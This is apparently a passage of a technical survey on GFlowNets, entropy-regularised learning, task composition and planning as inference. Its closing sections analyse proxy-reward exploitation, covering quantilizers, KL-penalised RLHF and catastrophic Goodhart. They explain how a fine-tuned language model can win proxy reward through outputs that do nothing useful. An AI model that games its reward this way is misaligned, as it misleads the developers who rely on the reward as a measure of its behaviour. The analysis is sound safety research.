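The four possible runs have equal prior probability and weights of 1, 2, 2 and 5, so PQ gets probability 4/10 instead of 2/8. Entropy-regularised learning at temperature 1, with log R as the final reward, has the same posterior and bias. Restoring the action prior corrected the path counting at the courier's square, but doesn't help here because this program already has a uniform prior.

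Bengio and colleagues show that when plans are sampled in proportion to reward, an object with reward R that can be built in n ways gets a weight of n · R. If eight different blocks can be added in any order, n is 40,320, so large molecules are sampled far more often than small ones with the same reward.

The correction uses a backward policy, P_B(s | s′), which gives the probability that a builder at s′ came from s. If PQ's two predecessors each have probability 1/2, PQ's reward splits into two flows of 1, so the flow through P is 1 + 1 = 2 and the flow through Q is 1 + 5 = 6. The builder therefore starts with P with probability 1/4. From P it makes PP or PQ with equal probability, and from Q it makes PQ with probability 1/6 and QQ with probability 5/6. The total probability of PQ is 1/4 · 1/2 + 3/4 · 1/6 = 1/4, as required. Adding `factor(Math.log(0.5))` to every run of the program that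 makes PQ has the same effect.

Other backward policies also work. If PQ always counts as having started with Q, the builder follows different routes but produces the molecules in the same proportions.

### Balancing a whole trajectory

As *GFlowNet Foundations* (2021) acknowledges, flow matching can need many updates to carry a reward back to the early steps. When the network finds a good object, the correction moves back one step at a time. Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*, instead compare the two ends of a complete trajectory:

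Z · Π_t P_F(s_{t+1} | s_t) = R(x) · Π_t P_B(s_t | s_{t+1})

P_F is the builder's policy, and Z is a learned estimate of the sum of all rewards. For the route to PQ through Q, the left side is 8 · 3/4 · 1/6 and the right side is 2 · 1/2, so both equal 1. Training minimises the squared difference between the logarithms of the two sides. This gives every step a training signal at once, though the signal can be noisier for long trajectories.

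*Towards Understanding and Improving GFlowNet Training* (2023) adds a guide that determines which routes receive credit. The guide can favour partial objects that many high-reward objects share.

### The link with entropy-regularised learning

*Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL* (Tiapkin, Naumov and colleagues, 2023) showed that entropy-regularised learning can give the right proportions even when an object has several routes. Early work on GFlowNets had concluded that this was possible only when every object has a single route. The 2023 method fixes a backward policy P_B, gives the agent a reward of log P_B(s | s′) at each building step and log R(x) at the end, and sets the entropy weight to 1. The best entropy-regularised policy is then the GFlowNet's policy, and the soft value of a state is the logarithm of its flow. In the example, each route to PQ has a return of log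 2 + log 1/2 = 0 and therefore a weight of 1, and the soft value at the start is log 8.

*Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments* (Deleu, Nouri and colleagues, 2024) extends the result to any temperature, provided the temperature also multiplies the backward correction. The paper also shows that trajectory balance corresponds to path consistency learning, an entropy-regularised method from 2017.

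The original experiments compared GFlowNets with entropy-regularised methods that lacked this correction. Tiapkin and colleagues added it to a relative of soft Q-learning. The corrected method learned faster on grid problems than three GFlowNet objectives with the same fixed backward policy, and it found more distinct high-scoring molecules than any of them on the molecule task. The poor early results of the entropy-regularised methods therefore came largely from the missing correction.

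A GFlowNet still differs in its target, which is a distribution over finished objects, while the usual maximum-entropy posterior is over trajectories. The two differ only when objects can be built in several ways. A GFlowNet can also train its backward policy, which often speeds up learning, but the equivalence proof does not cover this case. In all of this work each action has one certain outcome, so the sampler cannot favor a plan by assuming that chance events will turn out well.

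### Reward or exponentiated reward

A GFlowNet with R(x) = exp(r(x)/α) samples objects from a distribution with the same exponential form as the one used in control as inference, where r is the reward and α is the temperature. If a score is used directly as R, the relative probability of two objects depends on the ratio of their scores instead of the difference.

| Weight | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 5 |
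|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.125 | 0.250 | 0.625 |
| Score, after doubling all scores | 0.125 | 0.250 | 0.625 |
| Score, after adding 10 to all scores | 0.289 | 0.316 | 0.395 |
| exp(score) | 0.017 | 0.047 | 0.936 |
| exp(score), after doubling all scores | 0.000 | 0.002 | 0.997 |
| exp(score), after adding 10 to all scores | 0.017 | 0.047 | 0.936 |
| Score to the fourth power | 0.002 | 0.025 | 0.974 |

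When plans are sampled in proportion to reward, multiplying every reward by the same positive constant leaves the probabilities unchanged, but adding a constant changes them. The reverse is true when plans are sampled in proportion to the exponential of reward. Both methods therefore depend on how the score is defined. Bengio and colleagues, for example, had to rescale predicted binding energies so that most fell between 0 and 10 before using them as rewards.

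Plain proportional sampling can also favor high scores too weakly. If there are a thousand molecules with score 1 for every molecule with score 5, those with score 5 make up only 0.5 percent of the samples. Raising the scores to the fourth power increases this to 38 percent. The power acts as an inverse temperature for the logarithm of the score, so a designer who uses it still has to tune a temperature.

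### Molecules and peptides

In the molecule task, the builder joins blocks into a molecule that should bind to a particular protein, choosing among 100 to 2,000 actions at each step. The reward comes from a neural network trained on 300,000 molecules to predict the score of a docking simulation. Bengio and colleagues compared a GFlowNet with PPO and with MARS, which improves molecules through many small random edits.

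Among each method's 1,000 best molecules, the average similarity between pairs was 0.44 for the GFlowNet, 0.59 for MARS and 0.62 for PPO, on a scale where 1 means most alike. The GFlowNet also found more than 1,500 different molecular frameworks with a predicted score above 8, while MARS found fewer than 100.

Whitammer and colleagues tested trajectory balance on peptides, which are short chains of amino acids. The reward was a classifier's estimate of the probability that a peptide kills microbes. Diversity was the average number of edits separating two peptides. Among the 100 best of 2,048 samples, trajectory balance had an average reward of 0.85 and a diversity of 18.4, compared with 0.80 and 8.4 for soft actor-critic.

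The builder adds amino acids from left to right, so each peptide can be built in only one way, which makes flow matching equivalent to soft Q-learning. Flow matching scored 0.78 and 12.6. It has the same target as trajectory balance, so the gap between their scores reflects how well each method trains.

### Sampling reasoning steps

A language model that knows a question and its answer may still need to find the reasoning that connects them. Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*, treat the reasoning as a hidden variable with the posterior

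p(reasoning | question, answer) ∝ p(reasoning, answer | question)

The original model can compute the right-hand side for any proposed reasoning, and this value serves as the reward. A GFlowNet objective then trains a copy of the model to sample reasoning with probability proportional to the reward. This performs the E-step of expectation-maximization with a trained sampler instead of filtering.

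An experiment by Hu and colleagues shows how sampling in proportion to reward differs from maximising it. They asked a model for a random whole number between 0 and 100, and every valid number earned the same reward. After PPO training, the model gave valid numbers but still produced some far more often than others, because evening them out would not have increased the reward. GFlowNet training reduced the KL divergence between the model's distribution and an even one from 3.37 to less than 0.0001.

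In the main test, a model with 6 billion parameters solved addition and subtraction problems using a calculator that accepts only two numbers at a time. Training used 1,000 problems with answers and 50 worked demonstrations, all with three or four numbers. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Method | Three numbers | Four numbers | Five numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 72.1 | 19.6 | 12.8 |
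| PPO | 30.6 | 13.7 | 5.6 |
| GFlowNet | 95.2 | 75.4 | 40.7 |

PPO produced text that scored highly but did not even use the calculator correctly. Hu and colleagues attribute this to a reward that does not distinguish good reasoning from bad, and argue that matching the whole distribution is more robust to such flaws. Another possible reason is that the GFlowNet kept the demonstrations in its store of past trajectories, whereas PPO is designed to learn from its own recent samples.

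On a second task, deciding whether sentences from film reviews express an opinion, which method did better depended on the amount of data. With 10 labelled examples, the GFlowNet reached 71.4 percent and supervised fine-tuning 64.3 percent. With 50, supervised fine-tuning was slightly ahead, with 89.7 percent to the GFlowNet's 87.7 percent.

A language model writes from left to right, so there is only one route to each text and the backward correction disappears. These experiments therefore test a target and a training loss, but not the backward correction, which distinguishes GFlowNets from entropy-regularised learning.

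### Reasoning models after FlowRL

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, applied the idea to larger models and longer reasoning. Their target is

p(answer | question) ∝ (reference model's probability) · exp( β · normalised reward )

FlowRL uses the model before training as its reference model and sets β to 15. It normalises the reward as GRPO does, over eight answers per question. If half of the answers are correct, the exponential gives a correct answer more than a trillion times the weight of a wrong one. Wrong answers then have almost no probability in the target, so "matching the reward distribution" here mostly means keeping the reference model's proportions among the correct answers, which is also the target of exact filtering.

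FlowRL needed two changes to handle long answers. Dividing log probabilities by answer length prevented exploding gradients, and reweighting corrected for answers sampled from an older version of the model. Without the reweighting, average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks fell from 35.6 to 26.7 percent.

In *GFlowRL*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that FlowRL's learned estimate of Z contributes almost nothing. Replacing it with random noise slightly improved accuracy. This fits a theoretical result from Tiapkin and colleagues, who show that when the samples come from the current policy, log Z acts only as a baseline and so leaves the average update unchanged. The estimate can still add noise, and in one FlowRL run the gradient exploded at 55 of 421 steps. GFlowRL replaces the learned estimate with an average over the answers already sampled for the question, and limits the influence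 of extreme answers.

The table gives average accuracy on the same six benchmarks, in percent, for two sizes of the model Qwen2.5.

| Method | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.0 | 22.7 |
| GRPO | 32.5 | 38.3 |
| PPO | 32.0 | 43.3 |
| FlowRL | 35.6 | 48.4 |
| FlowRL with noise for log Z | 36.2 | – |
| GFlowRL without the limit | 37.0 | – |
| GFlowRL | 40.9 | – |

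Almost half of GFlowRL's lead over GRPO comes from limiting extreme answers, which stabilises training but is not part of matching a distribution. The two papers also share authors and use the same baseline scores, so they are not independent comparisons. The gains are smaller on stronger models. GFlowRL scored 78.3 percent to GRPO's 75.8 on a model with 30 billion parameters, and 83.4 to 82.4 on one with 235 billion. FlowRL did not converge on either model.

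Liu and colleagues had another language model rate the diversity of solutions from 1 to 5. GRPO scored 1.21, FlowRL 2.64 and GFlowRL 3.93. But the gain in diversity over GRPO varies widely between studies. *PowerFlow* (2026), which trains a model to match a sharpened version of its own distribution, used a different judge and reports 4.05 for its method and 3.93 for GRPO.

It is also doubtful that FlowRL reaches its target distribution. In a controlled test in *LAD*, Liu and colleagues gave it a synthetic target with three separate peaks. After 500 steps, its samples were spread almost evenly and did not fully match the target.

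### Missed modes

Sampling in proportion to reward is guaranteed only if balance holds on every trajectory, but training checks only the trajectories it visits. *Loss-Guided Auxiliary Agents for Overcoming Mode Collapse in GFlowNets* (2025) illustrates the problem with a chain of states that has high rewards at both ends and low rewards between them. As in DeepSea, undirected exploration almost never reaches the far end of a long chain, here because the agent can stop at each state. Meanwhile, the network can balance the flows near the start and appear to have finished learning.

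A separate region of high reward like this is called a mode. In *Mixture of GFlowNets*, Younis, Viviano and colleagues (2026) explain that larger batches help little because all the samples come from the same policy. They instead train several networks and use a classifier to divide each object's reward among them. The shares add up to the full reward, so the combined sampler still has the right target. They compared versions of this approach on a genetic design task with 1,024 best solutions, using the same total number of samples for each. 64 networks that also exchanged trajectories found 39 percent of the best solutions, independent networks found 31 percent, and 64 networks that pooled their updates found 20 percent. Adding networks did not help when the modes were few and far apart.

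Similar failures occur in language models. *Rooted Absorbed Prefix Trajectory Balance with Submodular Replay for GFlowNet Training* (2026) finds that different answers often begin with nearly identical text, and that the model drifts towards answers that are too short or too long. The paper attributes these problems to a reward that arrives only at the end of the text and to repeated training on a tiny fraction of the possible texts.

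### Errors in the reward

A GFlowNet samples in proportion to predicted reward, so it samples a molecule too often if the reward model overrates it. If the model gives PP a score of 8 instead of 1, a maximiser always makes PP. A proportional sampler makes PP 53 percent of the time and still makes QQ, the best molecule, 33 percent of the time, so a laboratory that tests a batch will probably find QQ. Raising the scores to the fourth power to favour better molecules reduces QQ's share to 13 percent. Small errors can also add up, because a thousand slightly overrated molecules can together take up most of the samples.

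In the best run on the molecule task, the GFlowNet found 2,339 molecules with predicted scores above 8, and only 39 of them were in the predictor's training data. Those scores are predictions, so they do not establish how well the new molecules bind. Bengio and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which the docking program checked 200 molecules per round and the predictor learned from the results. In that experiment, the GFlowNet consistently found molecules with better docking scores than MARS did.

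### Theories as objects

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, a co-inventor of GFlowNets, and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world and answer questions instead of pursuing goals. Such a system needs a posterior over theories, and GFlowNets are one way to train a network to sample theories in proportion to their posterior probability. The paper sets out a research plan, not a working system, and the experiments above sample molecules, peptides and reasoning steps, which are much simpler than theories of the world. Missed modes would be more serious here, because the system could overlook a dangerous action if the network never sampled the theories that predict the harm.

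## Does the framing make tasks easier to combine and uncertainty easier to express?

A courier has letters to post and a parcel to collect, but only has time for one stop. The road north leads to a post office, which earns 4 for the letters and nothing for the parcel, and to a depot, which earns 4 for the parcel and nothing for the letters. The road south leads to a small shop that handles both less well and earns 3 for each. In a probabilistic program, each task takes one line:

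```
var letters = {postOffice: 4, depot: 0, shop: 3}
var parcel  = {postOffice: 0, depot: 4, shop: 3}

var errands = function() {
  var road = uniformDraw(['north', 'south'])
  var stop = (road == 'south') ? 'shop'
                               : uniformDraw(['postOffice', 'depot'])
  factor(letters[stop] / 2)
  factor(parcel[stop] / 2)
  return road
}
```

Together, the two factors weight each run by the exponential of its average reward. That average is 3 for the shop and 2 for either northern stop, so the program goes south with probability 0.73. Adding a third task would take only one more line. The programmer still has to put the rewards on a common scale and avoid counting one requirement twice by writing "be punctual" and "don't be late" as separate factors.

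Here the computer solved the combined problem from scratch. It would be more useful if an agent that had already solved each task could merge the solutions. With certain outcomes, this works for posteriors over complete plans, which combine by multiplication:

p(plan | both tasks) ∝ p(plan | letters) · p(plan | parcel) / p(plan)

But most agents store a value for each state, which is an average over everything that could happen later. Adding two averages gives the average of the sum, but multiplying them usually doesn't give the average of the product, so "either goal" can be exact when "both goals" is not.

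### Either goal

Todorov, in *Compositionality of optimal control laws*, proved the exact case in 2009 for his linearly solvable problems. The tasks must share the same uncontrolled dynamics and the same running costs, and may differ only in their final costs f. The desirability z of a state is the exponential of minus its lowest expected total cost. If the final desirabilities of a new task are a weighted sum of those of solved tasks,

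exp(−f) = Σ_k w_k · exp(−f_k)

then z = Σ_k w_k · z_k in every state, because z solves a linear equation.

Suppose a street has an office at each end and two positions in between. Without control, the courier moves one position left or right at random each minute, and each minute costs 1. The position next to the left office has a desirability of 0.190 if only the left office will accept the parcel and 0.035 if only the right one will. If either office will accept it, the desirability is the sum of the two, 0.225. Solving the new task directly gives the same value.

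The new controller mixes the old ones, weighting each by w_k · z_k. At this position, the left-office controller has a weight of 0.84, which falls as the courier moves right. Todorov used the same rule on a simulated arm with two possible targets. The controller took the hand to one target or the other depending on where the hand started, and could switch targets if something pushed the hand off course.

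In *Will it Blend?*, van Niekerk, James and colleagues (2018) extended the result to soft Q-functions, for tasks with certain outcomes whose rewards differ only at the end:

Q(s, a) = α log Σ_k w_k · exp( Q_k(s, a) / α )

The weights add up to one. They matter less as the temperature α falls, and the formula approaches the largest of the Q_k. The restriction on rewards is important. *Leveraging Prior Knowledge in Reinforcement Learning via Double-Sided Bounds* (2023) also derives exact composition for tasks whose rewards agree everywhere except in the final states.

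With random outcomes, the exact posterior still combines in this way, but its recursion treats favorable outcomes as more likely than they are. The usual fix averages values instead of their exponentials, which makes the equation nonlinear.

For example, suppose one van reaches address A with probability 0.8 and otherwise gets lost, and a second van does the same for address B. A third van always arrives, half the time at A and half the time at B. If either address will do, the third van is best. But it scores only 0.5 on each separate task, so taking the larger of each van's two values would favor the other vans. Adding the success probabilities works for this single choice, but it can fail over several steps because each probability assumes that later choices serve its own goal.

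*A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra* (Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof, 2026) proves that in some random environments, every non-empty set of acceptable goals has a different best action. With 16 goals, there are 65,535 such sets.

### Both goals

To get a policy that satisfies two tasks at once, Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues (2018), in *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, average the tasks' soft Q-functions. They use the result as an approximate soft Q-function for a task whose reward is the average of the two original rewards.

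This goes wrong for the courier, who can't visit both northern stops. At temperature 1, the north road has a soft value of log(½e⁴ + ½e⁰), or 3.325, for the letters alone, and the same for the parcel alone. The south road has a value of 3 for each. Averaging leaves these values unchanged, so the merged policy goes north with probability 0.58. But the north road is worth only 2 when the tasks are combined. The average is too high because each task's value was calculated as if the courier would turn towards that task's stop. At temperature 0.1, the merged policy wrongly goes north almost every time.

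Haarnoja and colleagues prove that the averaged Q-function is never too low, and limit how far it can be too high. The limit depends on the Rényi divergence of the two policies, which at temperature 1 is

−2 log Σ_a √( π₁(a | s) · π₂(a | s) )

The divergence is zero if the policies agree and infinite if they have no action in common. The bound sums this divergence over future states, along the path where the policies disagree most. On the north road, one policy picks the post office with probability 0.98 and the other picks the depot with probability 0.98. The divergence is 2.65, so the bound guarantees only that the road is worth at least 0.675. A similar bound limits how much worse the merged policy can be than the best one. Two deterministic policies that disagree have an infinite divergence, so it helps here that soft policies are random.

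In a simulated test, one policy pushed a cylinder to a given horizontal position and another to a given vertical position. For three target points, the merged soft policies missed by an average of 0.11, 0.09 and 0.15, compared with 0.11, 0.12 and 0.18 for policies trained directly on the targets. The bound does not cover DDPG, a method with deterministic policies, but DDPG's merged policies missed by 0.19, 0.12 and 0.09. The bound is therefore a poor guide to which methods' policies will combine well in practice.

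The team also merged two policies on a real robot arm, one for stacking Lego blocks and one for avoiding an obstacle. With the obstacle in place, the stacking policy hit it every time but still stacked the blocks in 3 of 10 trials. The avoidance policy never stacked them. The merged policy avoided the obstacle and stacked the blocks in all 10 trials. These tasks suit averaging because many paths to the block also avoid the obstacle.

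### Correcting the merged value

Hunt, Barreto and colleagues (2018), in *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction*, show exactly how much to subtract. With two equally weighted tasks and one choice left, the correction is half the Rényi divergence. For the north road this is 1.325, which reduces the merged value from 3.325 to the correct 2. In longer tasks, the correction satisfies a recursive equation, and a neural network can learn it from the experience that trained the original policies.

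They tested this on tasks like the courier's, where two places each give a reward of 1 for one task and a third gives 0.75 for both. Plain averaging did poorly with a moving point, a simulated arm and a four-legged robot. Generalised policy improvement, a more cautious method, evaluates each old policy on the new task and acts on the higher value. It is guaranteed to do at least as well as either old policy. It reached the shared reward with the four-legged robot but mostly missed it with the arm. The corrected method reached it in all three cases.

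The drawback is that the agent has to learn a correction for every pair of tasks and every weighting it might need. Combining more than two tasks makes this much harder.

*A Boolean Task Algebra for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives an exact way to combine tasks that differ only in which goals they accept. Its method stores a separate value for reaching each possible goal. "Either" takes the larger of two values, "both" takes the smaller, and "not" swaps the accepted and rejected goals. "Both" here has the narrower meaning of ending at one place that both tasks accept, such as a blue square for the tasks "find something blue" and "find a square", not visiting two places. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof show that two stored solutions are enough for every such combination, one for the task that accepts every goal and one for the task that accepts none. This relies on deterministic outcomes.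 When they made the agent slip in a grid of rooms with 16 goals, the combined policies stayed close to the best possible return at low slip rates and fell behind as slipping increased.

### Merging generative planners

Diffusion planners generate whole trajectories, so multiplying their posteriors is correct, but sampling from the product is difficult. At each step from noise to trajectory, the model follows a "score", the slope of the log probability at the current noise level. *Feynman-Kac Correctors in Diffusion* (2025) explains that sampling with the sum of two models' scores does not produce samples from the product of their distributions, except in special cases.

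The reason is that multiplying two noisy distributions differs from adding noise to their product, as *A Diffusive Classification Loss for Learning Energy-based Generative Models* (2026) points out. Two identical bell curves with variance 1 have a product with variance 0.5, and adding noise of variance 1 raises this to 1.5. Adding the noise to each curve first and then multiplying gives a variance of 1.

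The standard correction gives the samples weights, as in sequential Monte Carlo. Many versions have the right target, but the weights can become very uneven. *Selecting Stable Sampling Dynamics for Compositional Diffusion* (Kim, Ahn and Chertkov, 2026) derives a setting that limits how fast the weights can change at any moment. This does not guarantee the best samples, and other settings sometimes did better in the paper's experiments.

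In robotics, *Compose Your Policies!* (Cao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) takes an unweighted average of the scores of two trained policies. The table gives average success rates in percent.

| Policies combined | First alone | Second alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 and Flow Policy, four tasks | 86.4 | 59.9 | 88.9 |
| Florence Policy-F and Flow Policy, four tasks | 78.8 | 59.9 | 86.4 |
| Camera and 3D-point policies, six two-armed tasks | 46 | 65 | 70 |

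On a real robot, the combined policy placed bottles in 13 of 20 trials, compared with 7 and 11 for the original policies. Cao and colleagues tried several mixing weights and kept the most successful, so the smaller gains may partly reflect that selection. The choice of weights matters a lot. In one task, policies that succeeded 42 and 62 percent of the time reached 86 percent when combined. In a hammering task, a policy that succeeded 76 percent of the time never did better than 61 percent when mixed with one that always failed.

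These results provide little evidence about combining tasks, because both policies in each pair were trained for the same task. The gain probably comes from their errors partly cancelling, which is also how Cao and colleagues explain it. In a further test, they replaced averaging with "and" and "or" rules. Two policies with average success rates of 39.2 and 29.6 percent reached 64.9 percent when combined with "and" and 63.8 percent with "or". If the benefit came from meeting two different requirements, these two success rates should have differed more.

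Combining models with different specialities takes more than a single weight per model. *From Global to Factor-Wise Expert Composition in Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) gives the example of one model that is reliable only for shape and another that is reliable only for colour. Multiplying their predictions lets the first model's arbitrary predictions about colour affect the result. The paper instead gives each model a separate weight for each aspect of the output.

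### One model for everything uncertain

A posterior over plans can keep several good plans available, so an agent can switch to another when one fails, as Todorov's arm did. The same program can also represent a noisy sensor, a hidden state and an unknown goal, each with its own `sample` statement.

This convenience comes from the probabilistic model, not from conditioning on success. A planner can use the same program to compute its beliefs and then choose the action with the highest expected reward under them. Conditioning everything on success at once is simpler to write, but it can change beliefs that should stay the same.

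### When the goal is uncertain

A courier thinks a customer's note is equally likely to mean "leave the parcel with the neighbour" or "deliver it in person". Plan A, leaving the parcel with the neighbour, scores 0 if the customer wanted this and −10 otherwise. Plan B, holding the parcel at the depot, scores −2 in both cases. The average score is −5 for plan A and −2 for plan B, so plan B is better.

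```
var score = {A: {neighbour: 0, inPerson: -10},
             B: {neighbour: -2, inPerson: -2}}

var hopefulCourier = function() {
  var goal = uniformDraw(['neighbour', 'inPerson'])
  var plan = uniformDraw(['A', 'B'])
  factor(score[plan][goal])
  return {plan: plan, goal: goal}
}
```

In this program, plan A has a weight of 0.5 · exp(0) + 0.5 · exp(−10), or 0.500, and plan B has a weight of exp(−2), or 0.135. The posterior probability of plan A is therefore 0.79. A courier who draws plans from this posterior scores −4.36 on average.

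The posterior probability that the customer wanted the neighbour to take the parcel also rises, from 0.5 to 0.89, although the courier has learned nothing about the customer. Among successful runs with plan A, it is 0.99995. A courier who knew the goal could choose the better plan each time and average −1 instead of −2, so phoning the customer is worthwhile if the call lowers that average by less than 1. But with a posterior so close to 1, the call would seem pointless.

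The arithmetic is the same as for the tow truck, where conditioning on success made good luck look likely. Levine's repair for random dynamics works here too if the goal is a hidden part of the starting state, whose distribution the repair holds fixed. In a program, the programmer can average over goals before exponentiating:

```
var carefulCourier = function(belief) {
  var plan = uniformDraw(['A', 'B'])
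  var expectedScore = expectation(belief, function(goal) {
    return score[plan][goal]
  })
  factor(expectedScore)
  return plan
}
```

The weights are now exp(−5) and exp(−2), so the courier chooses plan A with probability 0.05 and scores −2.14 on average. The belief about the goal comes from a separate inference, which conditions only on evidence such as the note.

Suppose the order form has a "neighbour" box. Eighty percent of customers who want the neighbour to take the parcel would tick it, and so would 20 percent of the others. A tick raises the probability of that goal to 0.8, where the two plans have the same average score. The careful courier prefers plan A only above 0.8. The hopeful courier prefers it at any probability above 0.135, so he would still choose it if the box were unticked, which lowers the probability to 0.2.

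As with the unknown action in the bandit, the gamble can be worth taking if the same customer will order many times and the courier can learn from the first result. But the hopeful courier would take it even for a single order.

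## Does conditioning change how a flawed objective is exploited?

The hopeful courier knew that the customer's goal was uncertain, but often a designer writes down a single reward that is wrong in a way nobody has noticed. A reward that someone writes down or learns from data is a proxy reward, which stands in for what they want. An exploit is an output that scores well on the proxy without doing what they want.

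Suppose a firm's software draws delivery plans from a prior and scores them. Ninety-nine percent of the plans are ordinary and score 0, and 1 percent are good and score 3. These scores match the plans' true value. But one plan in a million scores 10 and is worth nothing, because it marks every parcel as delivered and leaves them all in the depot.

### Four uses of the same score

The software can pick the plan with the highest score, weight the prior by the exponentiated score, or condition on the score reaching a threshold. It can also sample from a fixed top-scoring fraction of the prior. Jessica Taylor proposed this last method in *Quantilizers* (2016), and a system that uses it is called a quantilizer.

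| Use of the score | Probability of the exploit | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| None (draw from the prior) | 0.000001 | 0.03 |
| Maximise | 1 | 0 |
| Exponential, temperature 1 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| Exponential, temperature 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| Exponential, temperature 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Condition on a score of at least 3 | 0.0001 | 3.00 |
| Condition on a score of at least 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Sample from the top 1 percent | 0.0001 | 3.00 |
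| Sample from the top 0.01 percent | 0.01 | 2.97 |

The exponential does badly here at every temperature, reaching about 0.77 at best. A temperature low enough to favour the good plans also favours the exploit, which scores much higher. With a threshold, all plans that pass are equally acceptable, so the exploit is only one of about 10,000 acceptable plans at a threshold of 3, but it is the only one at a threshold of 5.

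A quantilizer fixes the share of plans that pass instead of the score they need. If it keeps a fraction q of the prior, no plan becomes more than 1/q times as probable. For any cost that is never negative, this gives

average cost under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) · average cost under the prior

With q at 1 percent, the average cost can rise at most a hundredfold, even if the designer doesn't know what the exploits are or how highly they score. The same 1/p limit applies to any hard condition, but here the designer chooses p directly.

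The guarantee is relative to the prior's average cost, so it is weaker when that average is high. If the depot plan costs the firm a million, the prior's average cost is 1, and the top 1 percent has an average cost of 100. The guarantee also weakens quickly if the software quantilizes each step separately. Over ten steps, a sequence of actions could become 100¹⁰ times as probable, so the guarantee is useful only when the software quantilizes complete plans. A quantilizer with a safe q also cannot reliably produce a brilliant plan that is as rare as the exploit.

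The exponential looks better when the exploit's score is only slightly too high. If the depot plan scored 4 instead of 10, its probability at a temperature of 0.3 would be 0.003, and the average true value would be 2.98.

### Fine-tuning a language model as inference

Developers of language models use the exponential all the time, though usually without computing it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of outputs, and a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer. The developer then fine-tunes the language model to maximise

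average reward − β · KL(new model ‖ original model)

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain what this penalty does. Let p₀ be the original model, and define the posterior

p*(x) = p₀(x) · exp( r(x) / β ) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. As with the maximum-entropy objective, maximising the penalised reward brings the new model as close as possible to this posterior in KL divergence. The original model takes the place of the action prior, and the penalty's coefficient β is the temperature.

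Without the KL penalty, the best model puts all its probability on the output with the highest reward. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and point out that it would happen even with a perfect reward. This is a problem because a language model should produce varied text. They also argue that training with the penalty works because it matches a distribution, since maximising reward without the penalty leads to degenerate text, while other methods that match a distribution work well without maximising a reward.

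This argument is convincing about collapse, but exploitation is a different problem. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model is always a proxy that a fine-tuned model can exploit, and that the Bayesian view offers little guidance on settings such as β.

For exploitation, the value of β matters a great deal. Consider an exploit with prior probability one in a million and a reward 10 units higher than every other output. Its odds against everything else are

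0.000001 · exp( 10 / β )

At β = 1 the odds of the exploit are 0.02 to 1, so the model rarely produces it. At β = 0.5 they are about 485 to 1. The odds are even at β = 0.72, where 10/β equals log 1,000,000, or 13.8. This crossover depends on how rare the exploit is and how large its advantage is, and the developer usually knows neither. It would be at 0.48 if the exploit were a thousand times rarer, and at 1.45 if its advantage were 20 units.

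The protection fails when the KL penalty is smaller than the extra reward from the exploit. A model that always produces the exploit has a KL divergence of 13.8 nats from the original, so its penalty is 13.8β, which is less than the 10 units of extra reward when β is below 0.72. The divergence grows only with the logarithm of the exploit's rarity, so even a model that always produces an extremely rare output is not very far from the original.

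In an early experiment reported in *SuperHF*, Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023) had a model generate 16 answers at a time, kept the one a reward model scored highest, and fine-tuned the model on it with a KL penalty. A stronger penalty lowered the reward somewhat but greatly reduced what they count as reward hacking. They measured hacking by how similar the model's outputs were to each other, which detects collapse better than it detects varied answers that all fool the reward model.

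### Errors with heavy tails

How far the penalty can be trusted depends on how common very large errors are. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy reward as a sum:

proxy reward = true utility + error

An error is heavy-tailed if the probability of very large values falls more slowly than any exponential. Otherwise it is light-tailed, like the bell curve.

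With heavy-tailed errors, a model can gain a large proxy reward while staying very close to the original in KL divergence. Suppose the error exceeds any x above 1 with probability 1/x³. The original model produces an error above 1,000 once in a billion outputs. A new model that does so 1 percent of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, gains about 15 units of reward with a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats. If it instead produces errors above a million once in 100,000 outputs, it gains the same 15 units with a divergence of 0.0003 nats.

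Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed reward, some policy achieves an arbitrarily large gain in reward with an arbitrarily small divergence from the original model. Nearly all of that policy's outputs are the same as the original model's, so its true utility need not improve. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when people aim for it. "Catastrophic" means that all the optimisation was wasted, not that the outcome is worse than the original model's.

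In this case the posterior does not exist, because the average of exp(reward/β) is infinite at every temperature. A real language model has finitely many possible outputs, so its posterior always exists, but the most extreme errors can dominate it.

The penalty is enough when errors are light-tailed and independent of utility. If utility and error are both normally distributed with variance 1, the posterior raises the mean of each by 1/β. Half of the extra reward is therefore true utility, which keeps increasing as the temperature β is lowered. The general theorem requires utility and error to be light-tailed and utility to be unbounded above.

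### Conditioning has the same weakness

A hard condition, which keeps only outputs whose reward exceeds a threshold, does not avoid the problem. Kwa and colleagues also study this case, again with independent errors. If the errors are heavy-tailed and very high utilities are sufficiently rarer than very high errors, the average utility of the selected outputs returns to the average without conditioning as the threshold rises. If the errors' tails fall fast enough, the average utility instead grows without limit as the threshold rises.

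The table shows the average utility after conditioning when utility follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The heavy-tailed errors are the same as in the previous example, and the light-tailed errors follow the same bell curve as utility.

| Minimum proxy reward | Heavy-tailed errors | Light-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 5.1 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 50 |

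When the error is heavy-tailed, conditioning on a high reward helps only if the threshold is modest. An output with a reward of 100 almost certainly has an ordinary utility and an error of about 100, because a utility near 100 is much less likely than an error that large.

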